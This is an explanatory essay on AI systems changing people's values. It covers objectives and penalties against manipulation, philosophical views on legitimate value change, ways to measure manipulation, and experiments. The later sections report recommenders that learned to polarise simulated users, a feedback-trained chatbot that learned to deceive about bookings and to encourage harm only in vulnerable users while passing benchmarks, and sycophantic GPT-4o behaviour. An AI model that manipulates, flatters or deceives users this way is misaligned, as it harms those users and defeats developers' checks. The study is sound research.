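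The results are just as cautious for Diana, who is lying on the couch scrolling through bad news while an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but once she is energetic, she wants them and thinks the trainer should nudge her even when she is tired. Her ratings are identical to Bob's, so tired Diana's veto keeps the trainer silent. The table compares three of the objectives for an AI that plans several steps ahead and replans at each step.

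| Person | Natural-shifts | Constrained | Unambiguous desirability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob, not yet converted | does nothing | does nothing | does nothing |
| Derek, still ambitious | pushes him into poetry | does nothing | does nothing |
| Diana, tired | does nothing | does nothing | does nothing |
| news reader | shows clickbait | shows ordinary news | shows ordinary news |

Carroll and colleagues accept that the test may often permit only inaction, and suggest that in such cases designers should ask whether to build the system at all. This advice is sensible for a system that spreads conspiracy theories, but rather severe for one that acts as a personal trainer.

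The "reachable" versions of a person also include some that the AI could create only by abusing its influence. If some policy could convince an adult that reading is dangerous, the person it would produce gets a veto over the literacy class, even though the AI does not intend to produce that person. A more persuasive AI can reach more versions of each person, so it faces more vetoes and has fewer permissible ways to help. Leaving out the versions that only manipulation would create requires knowing which changes are manipulation, and the test was attractive because it seemed to avoid that question.

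### What does it mean to do nothing?

All of these methods use some version of inaction as a baseline, but for many systems it isn't clear what inaction would be. A video service that did nothing would show a blank page, so Carroll and colleagues used random recommendations instead. In their simulation, these also moved users, towards the region opposite the one that the unpenalised recommenders favoured.

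Inaction is even harder to define for a system that millions of people already use. It could mean switching the system off today, or it could mean that the system had never existed. The first standard treats the influence the system has already had as part of people's natural state. It also sets a low bar for the system, because people may have come to depend on it. If a hospital has relied on an AI to schedule its operations for a decade, almost anything the AI does will look good compared with suddenly stopping. The second standard requires an estimate of how people would have developed over years without the system, when they might well have used a competitor's product instead.

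A chatbot has no obvious equivalent of random recommendations. Random replies would be nonsense, and an earlier version of the chatbot has an influence of its own. Developers commonly penalise a language model during training for moving too far from the model they started with. This limits how much the model's replies change, but even a small change, such as a few added words of flattery, can have a large effect on the reader.

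In 2024, Carroll and colleagues conceded that inaction is hard to define in practice. They still consider it useful for analysis, and argue that designers should be especially careful wherever they can't say what inaction would mean. Their position is reasonable, but it makes the concept of inaction more useful for warning designers than as part of a working objective.

Even a perfect estimate of natural change would be a doubtful standard, because people left alone don't always change for the better. Suppose Sam is sliding into a gambling habit that his AI assistant had nothing to do with. A good friend would try to talk him out of it, but an assistant following any of these four approaches would not. The natural-shifts objective evaluates the assistant by the preferences of the gambler Sam is about to become, who wants help placing bets. The constrained objective forbids the assistant to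 talk him out of it, because that would move him off his natural path. Under the test of unambiguous desirability, the gambler can veto the attempt. A path-specific agent that treats his habit as delicate has no reason to try, because it calculates as if the slide will continue whatever it does.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge a milder form of this problem. They suggest natural change as one kind of change that designers might be willing to trust, but they expect any list of trusted changes to be incomplete, so their penalty will also apply to some harmless changes.

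### How large should the penalty be?

The agent in search of ice cream shows why the size of a penalty matters. With a penalty of 5 for barging someone into the river, the agent still ends up with 5, compared with 1 for going the long way round. The penalty has to exceed 9, and the paper's illustration uses 11. This works because the designer knows the ice cream is worth 10. If it were worth 100, the agent would accept the penalty of 11 and barge.

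Carroll and colleagues' recommenders have a threshold of the same kind. If the value by current preferences has weight 1 and the other two values each have weight *w*, their figures for the far-sighted recommenders give a score of 7.49 − 1.17w without the penalty and 5.28 + 10.78w with it. The unpenalised recommender, which is manipulative, scores higher whenever *w* is below about 0.18. At the other extreme, if ν₁ and ν₂ add up to more than 1, the weight on E becomes negative and the recommender is rewarded for showing people things they currently dislike.

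There may be no good intermediate setting. Suppose a city's AI can send residents reminders of medical appointments, teach adults to read, or persuade everybody to expect less. It scores each option by its benefit, as residents would rate it afterwards, minus λ times how much it changes them compared with inaction. Reminders have a benefit of 3 and a change of 0.5, literacy classes have 6 and 4, and persuasion has 12 and 3.

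| λ | Do nothing | Reminders | Literacy class | Persuasion | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 | persuasion |
| 3 | 0 | 1.5 | −6 | 3 | persuasion |
| 5 | 0 | 0.5 | −14 | −3 | reminders |
| 7 | 0 | −0.5 | −22 | −9 | do nothing |

With a penalty below 3.6 the AI manipulates people, and with a penalty above 6 it does nothing for them. Between 3.6 and 6 it sends reminders, which is a reasonable outcome, but the designers would have to find that range without knowing all the AI's options in advance. If the AI later discovered a form of persuasion worth 24 for the same amount of change, the range would disappear, because only a penalty above 8 would stop the persuasion and any penalty above 6 already stops the reminders.

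The literacy class doesn't rank first at any value of λ, because it changes people more than the persuasion does. The penalty depends only on how much people change, whether or not they are glad of it.

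## Which changes in people's values should be allowed?

A penalty for changing people's values discourages a machine from running a literacy class as much as from running a persuasion campaign, unless its designers specify which changes are bad. The three hypothetical cases below show why those changes are difficult to specify.

- **Schooling.** Priya is eleven and would rather play games than study. An AI tutor teaches her for six years. By the end she loves history and is glad that nobody let her give up.
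- **Therapy.** Owen believes that he is worthless and ought to keep away from other people. He agrees to try a therapy chatbot, though he thinks it pointless. After some months he no longer holds the belief.
- **Recruitment.** Bob has no interest in conspiracy theories. An AI companion, which makes money for its owners by holding his attention, steers him towards a group of believers because he is lonely, and never tells him why. A year later he is a committed member and grateful for it.

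In each case the person rates the change badly beforehand and well afterwards. Carroll and colleagues based an argument on this similarity in 2024. Their examples of Bob and of Diana, the tired woman whose AI trainer could nudge her to exercise, have the same states, actions and ratings. Any rule that works out the best behaviour from those alone must treat the two cases alike, so no such rule can support nudging Diana but leaving Bob alone.

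One reply is that the description is incomplete and should include whatever distinguishes Bob from Diana. Carroll and colleagues don't dispute this, but they doubt that designers could collect all the relevant facts, especially for something like a social media feed, which influences people's hobbies, travel and politics. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about which facts matter most.

### Asking people afterwards

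The final objective rests on the standard that a change in someone's values is acceptable if they are glad of it later. This standard allows all three changes, because Priya, Owen and Bob are all glad of theirs. But the recruitment itself produced Bob's gratitude, and a more skilful recruiter would make him more grateful.

People can also endorse a loss without anyone setting out to persuade them. The philosopher Jon Elster wrote about adaptive preferences, which people form when they stop wanting what they can't have, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. If an AI gradually removed people's chances to make their own decisions, some of them would come to prefer having decisions made for them, so asking whether they were content would not reveal the problem.

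The same difficulty arises with nudging, which steers people's choices by changing how options are presented. *Agentic preferences* (Fabian and Dold, 2022) reports that critics of nudging see a serious obstacle in the fact that preferences can depend on the nudge itself. If a nudge changes what people want, the fact that they now want the result isn't enough to justify the nudge.

An obvious fix is to ask people beforehand as well as afterward. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, suggest that Meta could ask Facebook users how much time they want to spend on the site next month, have the recommender take the answer into account, and later ask whether they approve of any change. This protects Bob, who would have said no at the start, but Priya would have said no too. Owen's answer depends on what he is asked, because he agreed to the sessions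 but would not have agreed to lose a belief he thought was true.

A person's refusal beforehand is also less informative than it looks, because they can't consult the values they would have after the change. The philosopher L. A. Paul describes some experiences, such as becoming a parent, as personally transformative because they change a person's values. Someone who doesn't want a child may come to value one above almost everything else. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) concludes from this that an AI system that anchors people to their current values may keep them from the experiences through which values often change.

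The answer also depends on when the later question is asked. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people gave more priority to personal concerns after talking with a language model that had no persuasive aim, but the shift had receded by their next task. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), researchers used chatbots to push moral judgments in a chosen direction, and those shifts persisted for 14 days. Waiting two weeks to ask would therefore filter out the first kind of shift but count the second as a settled view.

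Endorsement seems more useful as one requirement among several. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) proposes that the more power a system has over people's preferences, the more its makers should have to show: that people endorse the change on reflection, can contest and reverse it, and know about the influence, and that independent measures of well-being agree. The companion that recruited Bob fails at least the requirement that people know about the influence, however grateful he is.

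### Weighing a person's selves against each other

Another approach gives every version of the person some say. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), a summary of his book of the same name, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew treats a person as a collective of past, present and future selves. The present self decides for the whole collective. It must give some weight to future selves, because they will live with the results, and it may owe something to past selves who made sacrifices for it.

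Suppose each self rates the outcomes from 0 to 10, and the later self whose rating counts for an outcome is the one who would exist in that outcome.

| Person | Present self: change | Present self: no change | Later self if changed | Later self if unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | 2 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Owen | 2 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| Bob | 2 | 6 | 10 | 6 |

If the later self has a weight of 0.4 and the present self 0.6, schooling scores 5.2 against 6 for leaving Priya alone. Therapy scores 4.8 against 5.6 for no change, and recruitment 5.2 against 6. All three changes score higher than no change when the later self's weight is above 0.5 and lower when it is below, so no choice of weights between present and later selves allows schooling and forbids recruitment.

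Counting people's past selves can break this pattern. Suppose that before Owen came to think he was worthless, he gave up a good job to live near his friends. His earlier self rates therapy at 8 and no therapy at 2. With weights of 0.2 for the past, 0.5 for the present and 0.3 for the future, therapy now wins by 5.3 to 4.9. If Bob's and Priya's earlier selves agree with their present ones, changing either of them still loses by 4.4 to 6 under the same weights. So Owen gets therapy and Bob is protected from being changed, but Priya doesn't go to school.

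Pettigrew doesn't say what the weights should be. He writes that the duty to other selves leaves "a lot of wiggle room". That is reasonable advice for someone thinking about adoption, but it doesn't give an engineer a number to use. Like the real-time objective, the method also assumes that different selves' ratings are on the same scale, which is disputed.

The most serious difficulty arises when an AI weighs the values of a person's selves at different times. In Pettigrew's account, the present self decides for a collective it belongs to, and will hand over to the next self. An AI is outside the collective but can influence which selves join it. If later selves have enough weight, the AI can gain by producing enthusiastic ones.

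### The values people would have if they knew better

The next view doesn't leave the decision to any self that actually exists. In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should aim at humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition": roughly, what people would want with more knowledge, quicker thought, characters closer to those they aspire to, and a longer history of growing up together. His proposal concerns humanity as a whole, but Carroll and colleagues apply the same thinking to one person. In their model it is an example of the privileged-reward objective, which picks out a single cognitive state, θ\*, as the correct judge of every step:

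Σ R_θ\*(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summed from t = 0 to H − 1.

This handles the recruitment case well. If Bob knew all the evidence, he would know that the conspiracy theory was false, and would presumably not want an AI to convert him to it. A better-informed Owen would want the therapy. Priya's case is harder, because a Priya who knows a great deal of history has in effect already been to school, so the designers have chosen an educated judge to decide whether education is good for her.

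That shows the main weakness of the approach, which is that somebody must choose the idealisation. More knowledge might leave Priya indifferent to history, while becoming more like the person she wishes she were might turn her into a professional gamer. Different improvements could lead to different values, and the result could also depend on which improvement the machine makes first.

There is also no ideal person to ask. Carroll and colleagues compare the proposal with the ideal observer, an older idea in ethics of someone who is fully informed, impartial and calm. The philosopher Roderick Firth even required the observer to be omniscient. Designers could instead start from real people's answers and remove the effects of error and bias, but they can't tell from behaviour alone which parts of it are errors.

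Even if the designers found θ\*, the AI could still push people away from it, as happened with Derek the poet. An AI that is confident it knows what an ideal Bob would want also has little reason to listen to the actual Bob.

### How the change came about

Nora Ammann focuses on how values change rather than on who judges the change. She argues in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. The second requirement gives designers a reason to object to lock-in as well as manipulation.

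She takes the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it describes how an institution came by its power. Her examples are people who come to love jazz. Jazz bores Daniel, but he suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening and going to concerts until he appreciates it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love the music. Both end up with the same taste, so anyone who objects only to what happened to Elsa must be objecting to the process.

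Ammann's tentative explanation is that Daniel directed his own change and could have slowed, stopped or reversed it at any point. It also offers an answer to Paul's problem. Daniel can't yet appreciate jazz, but he has an inkling that it is worth appreciating, and the philosopher Agnes Callard argues that acting on such an inkling can be rational. A designer might therefore look for signs that a person is trying to acquire a value, without having to decide whether the old self or the new one is right.

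Owen's therapy counts as legitimate as long as he can stop it and the chatbot doesn't pressure him. Bob's recruitment doesn't, because the companion hid its purpose and exploited his loneliness. If Bob had found the theory by himself, read about it openly for a year and joined freely, his conversion might well count as legitimate, even though the theory would still be false. Priya's schooling is harder to judge because she didn't choose it and can't leave. Ammann calls her account a starting point and says it still needs testing against education and parenting.

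Requiring that people can always turn back also rules out some good changes. Someone crossing a rope bridge may be safest if they can't stop in the middle, and a treatment for addiction might work the same way. Ammann accepts this drawback. Her view would forbid pressing a button that made everyone peaceful, unless the button somehow involved a legitimate process for everyone. That is a lot to give up, but whoever held such a button could also use it for other purposes.

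Some researchers have tried to turn the process view into something people can check. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with chatbots, includes instructions for separating distorted values from real moral learning. A change counts as learning if the user reflected on the AI's perspective, integrated it thoughtfully and feels that the result represents their own values. A change that follows from correcting a factual mistake doesn't count as distortion, and neither does doubt that began elsewhere, such as in therapy or a religious community. These distinctions are sensible, and under them Owen's chatbot wouldn't count as distorting values. But the test depends partly on how the user feels about the new values, and Bob feels very good about his, which would count towards treating his change as learning.

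*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a cruder rule that limits both the total change a system may cause in someone's preferences and the change it may cause in any single step. If preferences are represented as probabilities over choices, designers can measure a shift as the distance between the probability distributions before and after it. If they can't see the preferences, they can compare what the person would do in the same situation before and after. The paper also suggests comparing an AI tutor's influence with a human tutor's, which makes much better sense for Priya than a comparison with no teaching.

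However, a rule that limits only the amount and speed of change allows any method. If the limits are 1 unit a month and 12 units in all, a companion can stay within them and still recruit Bob in a year. The limits would work better against a system that tried to radicalise him in a weekend.

### Protecting the capacity to choose

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, would protect people's agency, meaning their power to choose and pursue goals, whatever those goals are. They object to the common aim of making AI do what people intend, because an AI can reshape intentions, and the easiest way to satisfy them may be to leave people with fewer and simpler ones. They conclude that designers can't assume serving people's wishes will preserve agency, and have to make it a separate objective with its own penalty.

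They support this with small simulations in which a truthful, non-coercive AI recommends actions to a person and tries to do what the person intends. If the AI can affect how much the person values different actions, the person's goals can still change drastically, even when its influence is ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. Repetition presumably makes up for the weakness. They tentatively suggest fixed limits on the AI's influence over values, much like the budget in *Constructive Alignment*. The simulations show that honesty and good intentions aren't enough in principle to prevent such changes, though a toy model can't show how large the effect would be in real people.

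This view gives the answers most people would want in the three cases. Schooling gives Priya more options later, even if she hates it now. Therapy lets Owen have friends again. If Bob's group cuts him off from his family and other sources of information, he has lost agency, however happy he is. The objection to recruiting him is much weaker if he remains free to read, argue and leave the group.

Agency is hard to measure because people can feel in control when they aren't. Mitelut and colleagues therefore argue that AI systems, rather than the people affected, must increasingly evaluate it, which would give those systems a great deal of power. They even suggest in a footnote that an AI that chose people's goals for them might be safer than one that pursued the goals people chose, which is hard to square with their defence of human agency. They also propose testing how well an AI can predict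 a person's future choices, and say that accuracy above some level, such as 30 per cent, might mean that the AI had pre-empted the person's agency. But accurate prediction doesn't show this, since a husband can predict what his wife will order in a restaurant without taking the choice away from her.

Counting options has problems too. Marriage, medical training and joining a monastery all close off other lives, and people often choose them for that reason. A machine that tried to keep everyone's options open would discourage such commitments. Mitelut and colleagues also acknowledge that evaluating everyone's agency is computationally intractable.

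### Norms for the machine's role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target, whereas every view so far has tried to find the right preferences or protect the process that forms them. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, and may have no settled way to weigh, for example, honesty against kindness. Training a machine on a single reward function assumes that a person's preferences are complete, don't change, and don't depend on the setting or on other people. Once preferences change or conflict, it is unclear what it would mean to be aligned with them.

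One proposal is for AI systems to follow standards that fit their social roles, as teachers and doctors do. A system with a narrow task would follow the norms of that task, and a general assistant would follow an ideal of what a good assistant does. The people affected by a system would negotiate its standards. There would be many systems with different standards, and nobody would need to add up all of humanity's preferences.

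The ratings leave out the role of whoever is influencing the person, and roles come with norms about what influence is acceptable. A tutor's job includes changing what pupils care about, within a curriculum and under the supervision of parents and inspectors. A therapist may challenge a patient's beliefs but must have consent and put the patient's interests first. A companion should not secretly recruit its user for anything. The ratings in Priya's case and Bob's are identical, but the role norms allow one change and forbid the other. Applying these norms doesn't require deciding whether the later self is wiser than the earlier one.

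The proposal is weakest on where the norms come from. A tutor in 1800 who taught girls to be obedient was fulfilling the role as most people then understood it. Negotiating the norms helps only if the right people take part, and a company that runs a companion app has the money to influence the negotiation and can reach many of the other participants through the app. The norms would also need revising, which raises the problem of updates again. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe their arguments as relatively brief and present them as a research agenda.

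It is also impractical to consult everyone about each decision. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) starts from a similar ideal, in which an AI acts on principles that the affected people would agree to, and proposes quicker approximations for when working out the full agreement would take too long. People already seem to use such approximations when they make decisions that affect others. A tutor could follow a school's rules most of the time and work out what everyone would accept only in cases the rules don't cover.

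### Where the verdicts differ

| View | Schooling | Therapy | Recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| later endorsement | allow | allow | allow |
| weighted selves, more than half on the later self | allow | allow | allow |
| idealised values | allow | allow | forbid if the theory is false |
| legitimate process | doubtful, because Priya can't leave | allow while Owen can stop | forbid |
| capacity to choose | allow | allow | forbid if it isolates Bob |
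| norms for the role | allow within the curriculum | allow with consent | forbid |

All six allow the change in Owen if the later self gets enough weight, so therapy with consent is probably the safest kind of influence for designers to permit. The disagreement about Bob is narrower than it looks, because later endorsement and weighted selves depend on ratings that the recruiter can produce. That is a good reason not to rely on either alone.

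The other four reject Bob's recruitment for different reasons, so small changes to the story could lead them to different verdicts. If the theory were true, idealised values might favour converting him, but a concern for process would still rule out the companion's secrecy. If the companion had argued openly for the theory and Bob had agreed to listen, the process would be much less objectionable, but an ideal Bob would still reject a false theory. If the group gave a lonely man friends and confidence, a concern for protecting his capacity to choose might count in favour of recruiting him.

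For an AI that deals with adults, combining role norms with a requirement of legitimate process seems most workable. The norms can allow a tutor to do things that a companion may not, and the process requirement limits the methods either may use. Children are a harder case because someone else has to consent for them.

### Which marks of manipulation could be measured?

Any such combination needs a way to recognise manipulation. Carroll and colleagues reviewed existing definitions in 2023 and found that they use four criteria.

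| Mark | Meaning | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| incentive | changing people increases the system's reward in training | trace whether its actions can affect its reward by way of the person |
| intent | the system acts as if it were planning to have that effect | block one method of influence and see whether it finds another |
| covertness | the person doesn't know how the system is trying to change them | ask the person, or see whether they can predict what the system does |
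| harm | the person ends up worse off than if the system had not acted | compare the person with an estimate of how they would otherwise have developed |

**Incentives** are the easiest to examine for anyone with access to the training set-up. Researchers can draw a causal diagram and look for a path from the system's action, through the person, to the reward. Examining the reward function alone isn't enough to rule out manipulation, because a language model can also pick up manipulative habits by imitating novels and internet arguments. An incentive doesn't prove manipulation either, since the system may never learn to exploit it during training.

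**Intent** here describes a system's behaviour and doesn't imply that the system has a mind. One definition counts an effect as intended if the system could have acted otherwise, could foresee the effect and benefited from it. Checking this requires knowing what the system predicts, and language models don't keep their predictions in a readable form. A more practical test is to make one of the system's methods stop working and see whether it switches to another. If Bob stopped answering the companion's messages about the group and it began to send him videos on the same subject, that would be evidence of a plan. There is no agreement on how much evidence is enough. Laws also differ on whether intent is required, since market manipulation must be intentional in the United States but not in the United Kingdom.

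**Covertness** distinguishes manipulation from persuasion and coercion. Carroll and colleagues call influence persuasion if the person knows about it and assents, and coercion if the person knows but doesn't assent. By these definitions, Priya's compulsory lessons are closer to coercion than to manipulation. Researchers can ask people what they know, but people tend to agree with whatever a question suggests. Almost nobody understands how a recommender works, so nearly every recommendation would count as covert if ignorance of the algorithm were enough. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire.

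**Harm** is the hardest to measure without taking sides. An estimate of how Bob would have developed without the companion can show how much the companion changed him, but not whether he is worse off. Some influence seems both manipulative and beneficial. For example, far more people are registered as organ donors when a government registers everyone who doesn't object than when people have to sign up, largely because changing the default takes effort.

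Some researchers have proposed counting all intentional influence as manipulation, so that they don't have to judge which influence is harmful. Carroll and colleagues reply that software that chooses the order of mathematics exercises has an incentive to change what pupils believe, and would be useless if it didn't act on it. A person can also ask a recommender system to get them more interested in mathematics.

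The tutor, the therapist and the companion may all have an incentive to change the person, and may all plan to do it. They differ in how open they are and how much harm they do. Incentives and plans are easier to test for than openness and harm, but they don't distinguish Priya's tutor from Bob's companion.

Recent experiments use a simpler measure, the change in a user's beliefs. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from the user, and uses this measure to test whether an interface that discloses manipulative tactics can counter them. The measure works in an experiment because the researchers set the hidden objective themselves, but elsewhere a change in belief could equally result from good teaching.

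Outside researchers also have trouble getting access to the relevant systems, because companies have little reason to let anyone look for manipulation in their products. Simulated users may not respond as people do. Deliberately manipulating real people in a laboratory raises ethical problems, and slow effects may not appear during a study. Carroll and colleagues recommend acting before there is an agreed definition of manipulation, by making audits easier, reducing the commercial incentives to build manipulative systems, and helping users understand what the systems do.

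## What has been observed in trained systems?

The worry that AI systems will change people's values instead of serving them rests on three claims: that training rewards influence, that the trained system learns to exert it, and that this influence changes people's values lastingly. The worry about keeping a system's utility function current rests on a separate claim, that systems resist changes to their goals. Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish the others. For example, training might reward a recommender for a kind of influence it never learns to exert, and a chatbot might flatter someone every day for a year without changing what she cares about.

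### Simulated recommenders

The earliest experiments used simulated users whose reactions the researchers programmed. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) begins with a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can raise its score by predicting better or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict.

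Developers sometimes rely on a short horizon to keep a system from pursuing such changes. Krueger and colleagues tested whether this still works when the training algorithm changes. In one test, an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point now and raises it by a full point at the next step. An agent that considers only its present reward should defect every time, and agents with ordinary training nearly always did.

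The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations the agents often learned to cooperate, although each still counted only its present reward. The selection step favoured learners that were benefiting from their own earlier cooperation. Even without that step, a Q-learning agent cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs. Its present move usually matched its last one, so cooperating tended to coincide with high rewards.

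Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news service. Whenever an article takes the top position, the user who sees it becomes more interested in its topic, and users who like what they see come back more often. The recommender must predict which article each user will click. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically dominated the audience. The extra change appeared only in learners more than 60 per cent accurate, so a system may look harmless only because it is too weak to learn to cause this change.

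The researchers programmed these users to drift, so the experiment doesn't show how easily real people change. It does show that changing the training algorithm can expose a dormant incentive even when the objective stays the same. The paper's remedy, context swapping, repeatedly moves each learner to a different copy of the environment, so that another learner gets the benefit of any influence it had on the previous copy. This removed most of the unwanted behaviour in the simple tests but worked poorly in the news service.

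Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, gave a recommender a more obvious opportunity to manipulate users. The recommender shows a user 30 political articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a reward for each click. Seeing an article from the opposing side makes a partisan user more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a probability of 75 per cent. The researchers based this simplified rule on evidence that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

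One simulated user starts with a 40 per cent chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance of clicking a right-wing one. Thirty left-wing articles would bring 12 clicks on average. But suppose that seeing ten right-wing articles shifts this user's preferences as far as they can go. Those ten bring only one click on average, but the remaining twenty articles then bring 15, for a total of 16.

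The trained recommender learned a plan of this kind. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session inferring the user's political side and the second quarter showing mostly articles from the other side. It then showed articles from the user's own side until the end. It did this to both left-wing and right-wing users, including some who were absent from training, but not to the centrist, whom it could not polarise.

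A much cruder recommender scored about as well. It picked at random for the first ten articles and then stuck to whichever source had done best. The manipulative plan had little advantage, yet repeated training runs kept arriving at it. Designers therefore can't assume that a system won't manipulate users when the gain is small. But this is one small environment, and the researchers built in the weakness that the algorithm exploited. Researchers also built in the weakness of the simulated users whose tastes Carroll and colleagues' recommender learned to shift in 2022.

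Kasirzadeh and Evans also argue that most of the remedies Everitt and colleagues studied for reward tampering don't apply to recommenders. A recommender changes the user, who is part of its environment, but not its reward function, since a click earns the same reward throughout. Judging recommendations by a fixed model of the user's tastes would remove the incentive to change the user, but it would also lock the recommender into those tastes even if the user's own tastes later changed.

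### Language models trained on user feedback

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied the question in chatbots. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model. In each round, it talked to users played by other language models, who gave its replies a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Further training then made the approved kinds of reply more likely. The researchers wrote 28 scenarios of four types, with about 128,000 different openings.

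| Conversation | What pleased the simulated user | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| therapy, with a user who wants to do something harmful | support for the desire | encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| booking, with an error the user can't see | no mention of the error | claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| advice, with a user undecided about a harmful act | a good experience after doing it | leave out the drawbacks |
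| politics, with a user whose question reveals an opinion | agreement | agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The model behaved well at the start, except in some advice conversations. It developed the harmful habits within a few rounds by trying random variations and keeping those that users liked. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters developed similar habits.

Real therapy users would probably not all reward encouragement to take drugs, so the researchers made most of the simulated users sensible and gave the rest a background that implied they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else proper advice. A developer who read a hundred conversations at random would expect to see about two bad ones.

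Standard tests also missed the problem. The trained models often scored no worse than the original model on benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery). When 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, their scores did not differ from the original's.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They mixed ordinary safety data into the training data, up to three quarters of the total, which barely reduced the harm but improved the benchmark scores. They also had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This helped more in some scenarios, but in the booking conversations it only changed the chatbot's method of deception, from lying about bookings to asking users whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. Users would soon have discovered the lies for themselves, whereas the new method is harder to detect.

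When the researchers gave a trained model a private scratchpad, it nearly always justified harmful replies as being for the user's own good and was often willing to deceive people for that purpose. A language model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produced its answer, and the researchers draw no firm conclusion from this apparent evidence of intent.

These experiments show that feedback can reward manipulation and that a language model can learn to manipulate, provided that real users resemble the simulated ones in the relevant way. Williams and colleagues concede that the advice scenario is unrealistic. Their conversations lasted one or two exchanges, and training over up to ten steps was too unstable to produce noticeably more harm. They point to a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which real people gave the feedback and models learned to convince them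 that wrong answers were right. Williams and colleagues' own experiments had no human participants, so the results can't show whether anyone's values would have changed.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first post about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

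The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of past conversations. In what it calls an early assessment, OpenAI says it believes that the ratings signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers. OpenAI published no experiment that removed only the ratings signal.

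The failure of the safeguards is better documented. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model because users had responded well, but their approval is weak evidence when the suspected fault is that the model pleases people too much.

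According to the first post, the problem came from too much attention to short-term feedback, and long-term satisfaction will be given heavy weight. This change should help against flattery that people soon tire of, but it has the same weakness as any test that relies on asking people afterwards.

### What sycophantic assistants do to people

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how often 11 leading models endorse what a user has done. They used 2,000 posts from an internet forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time on average.

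They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants imagined themselves in such a quarrel and read an AI's reply. In the other, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. In each experiment, half the participants got a sycophantic AI and half got one that didn't automatically take their side. The ratings below use a scale from 1 to 7.

| Effect of the sycophantic AI | Imagined quarrel | Real conflict |
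|---|---|---|
| belief that one was in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.45 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller for real conflicts, where people presumably already had firm opinions. Participants also rated the sycophantic replies about 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again. A company that trained on such ratings would therefore reward the replies that made people less willing to apologise.

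These experiments compare one AI with another, so they don't show whether people would have judged better without AI. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) made that comparison with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, such as how to invest or how much money to share with a stranger. Participants first indicated which way they were leaning. Some then talked to a chatbot before deciding, and the others decided without one.

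The chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument if it supported the user's leaning. Yet it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations on average. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82 per cent had expected the chatbot to move them further apart. People who had talked to the chatbot also did slightly better on questions with a correct answer. The likely explanation is that even a flattering adviser mentions things the user hadn't thought of.

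A version instructed to be even more sycophantic brought people together less, but it didn't drive them apart compared with having no chatbot. So sycophancy does push people towards what they already think, as Cheng and colleagues found, but useful information can outweigh that effect. This is less certain in a quarrel with a friend, because the chatbot has heard only one side and may have little information to add.

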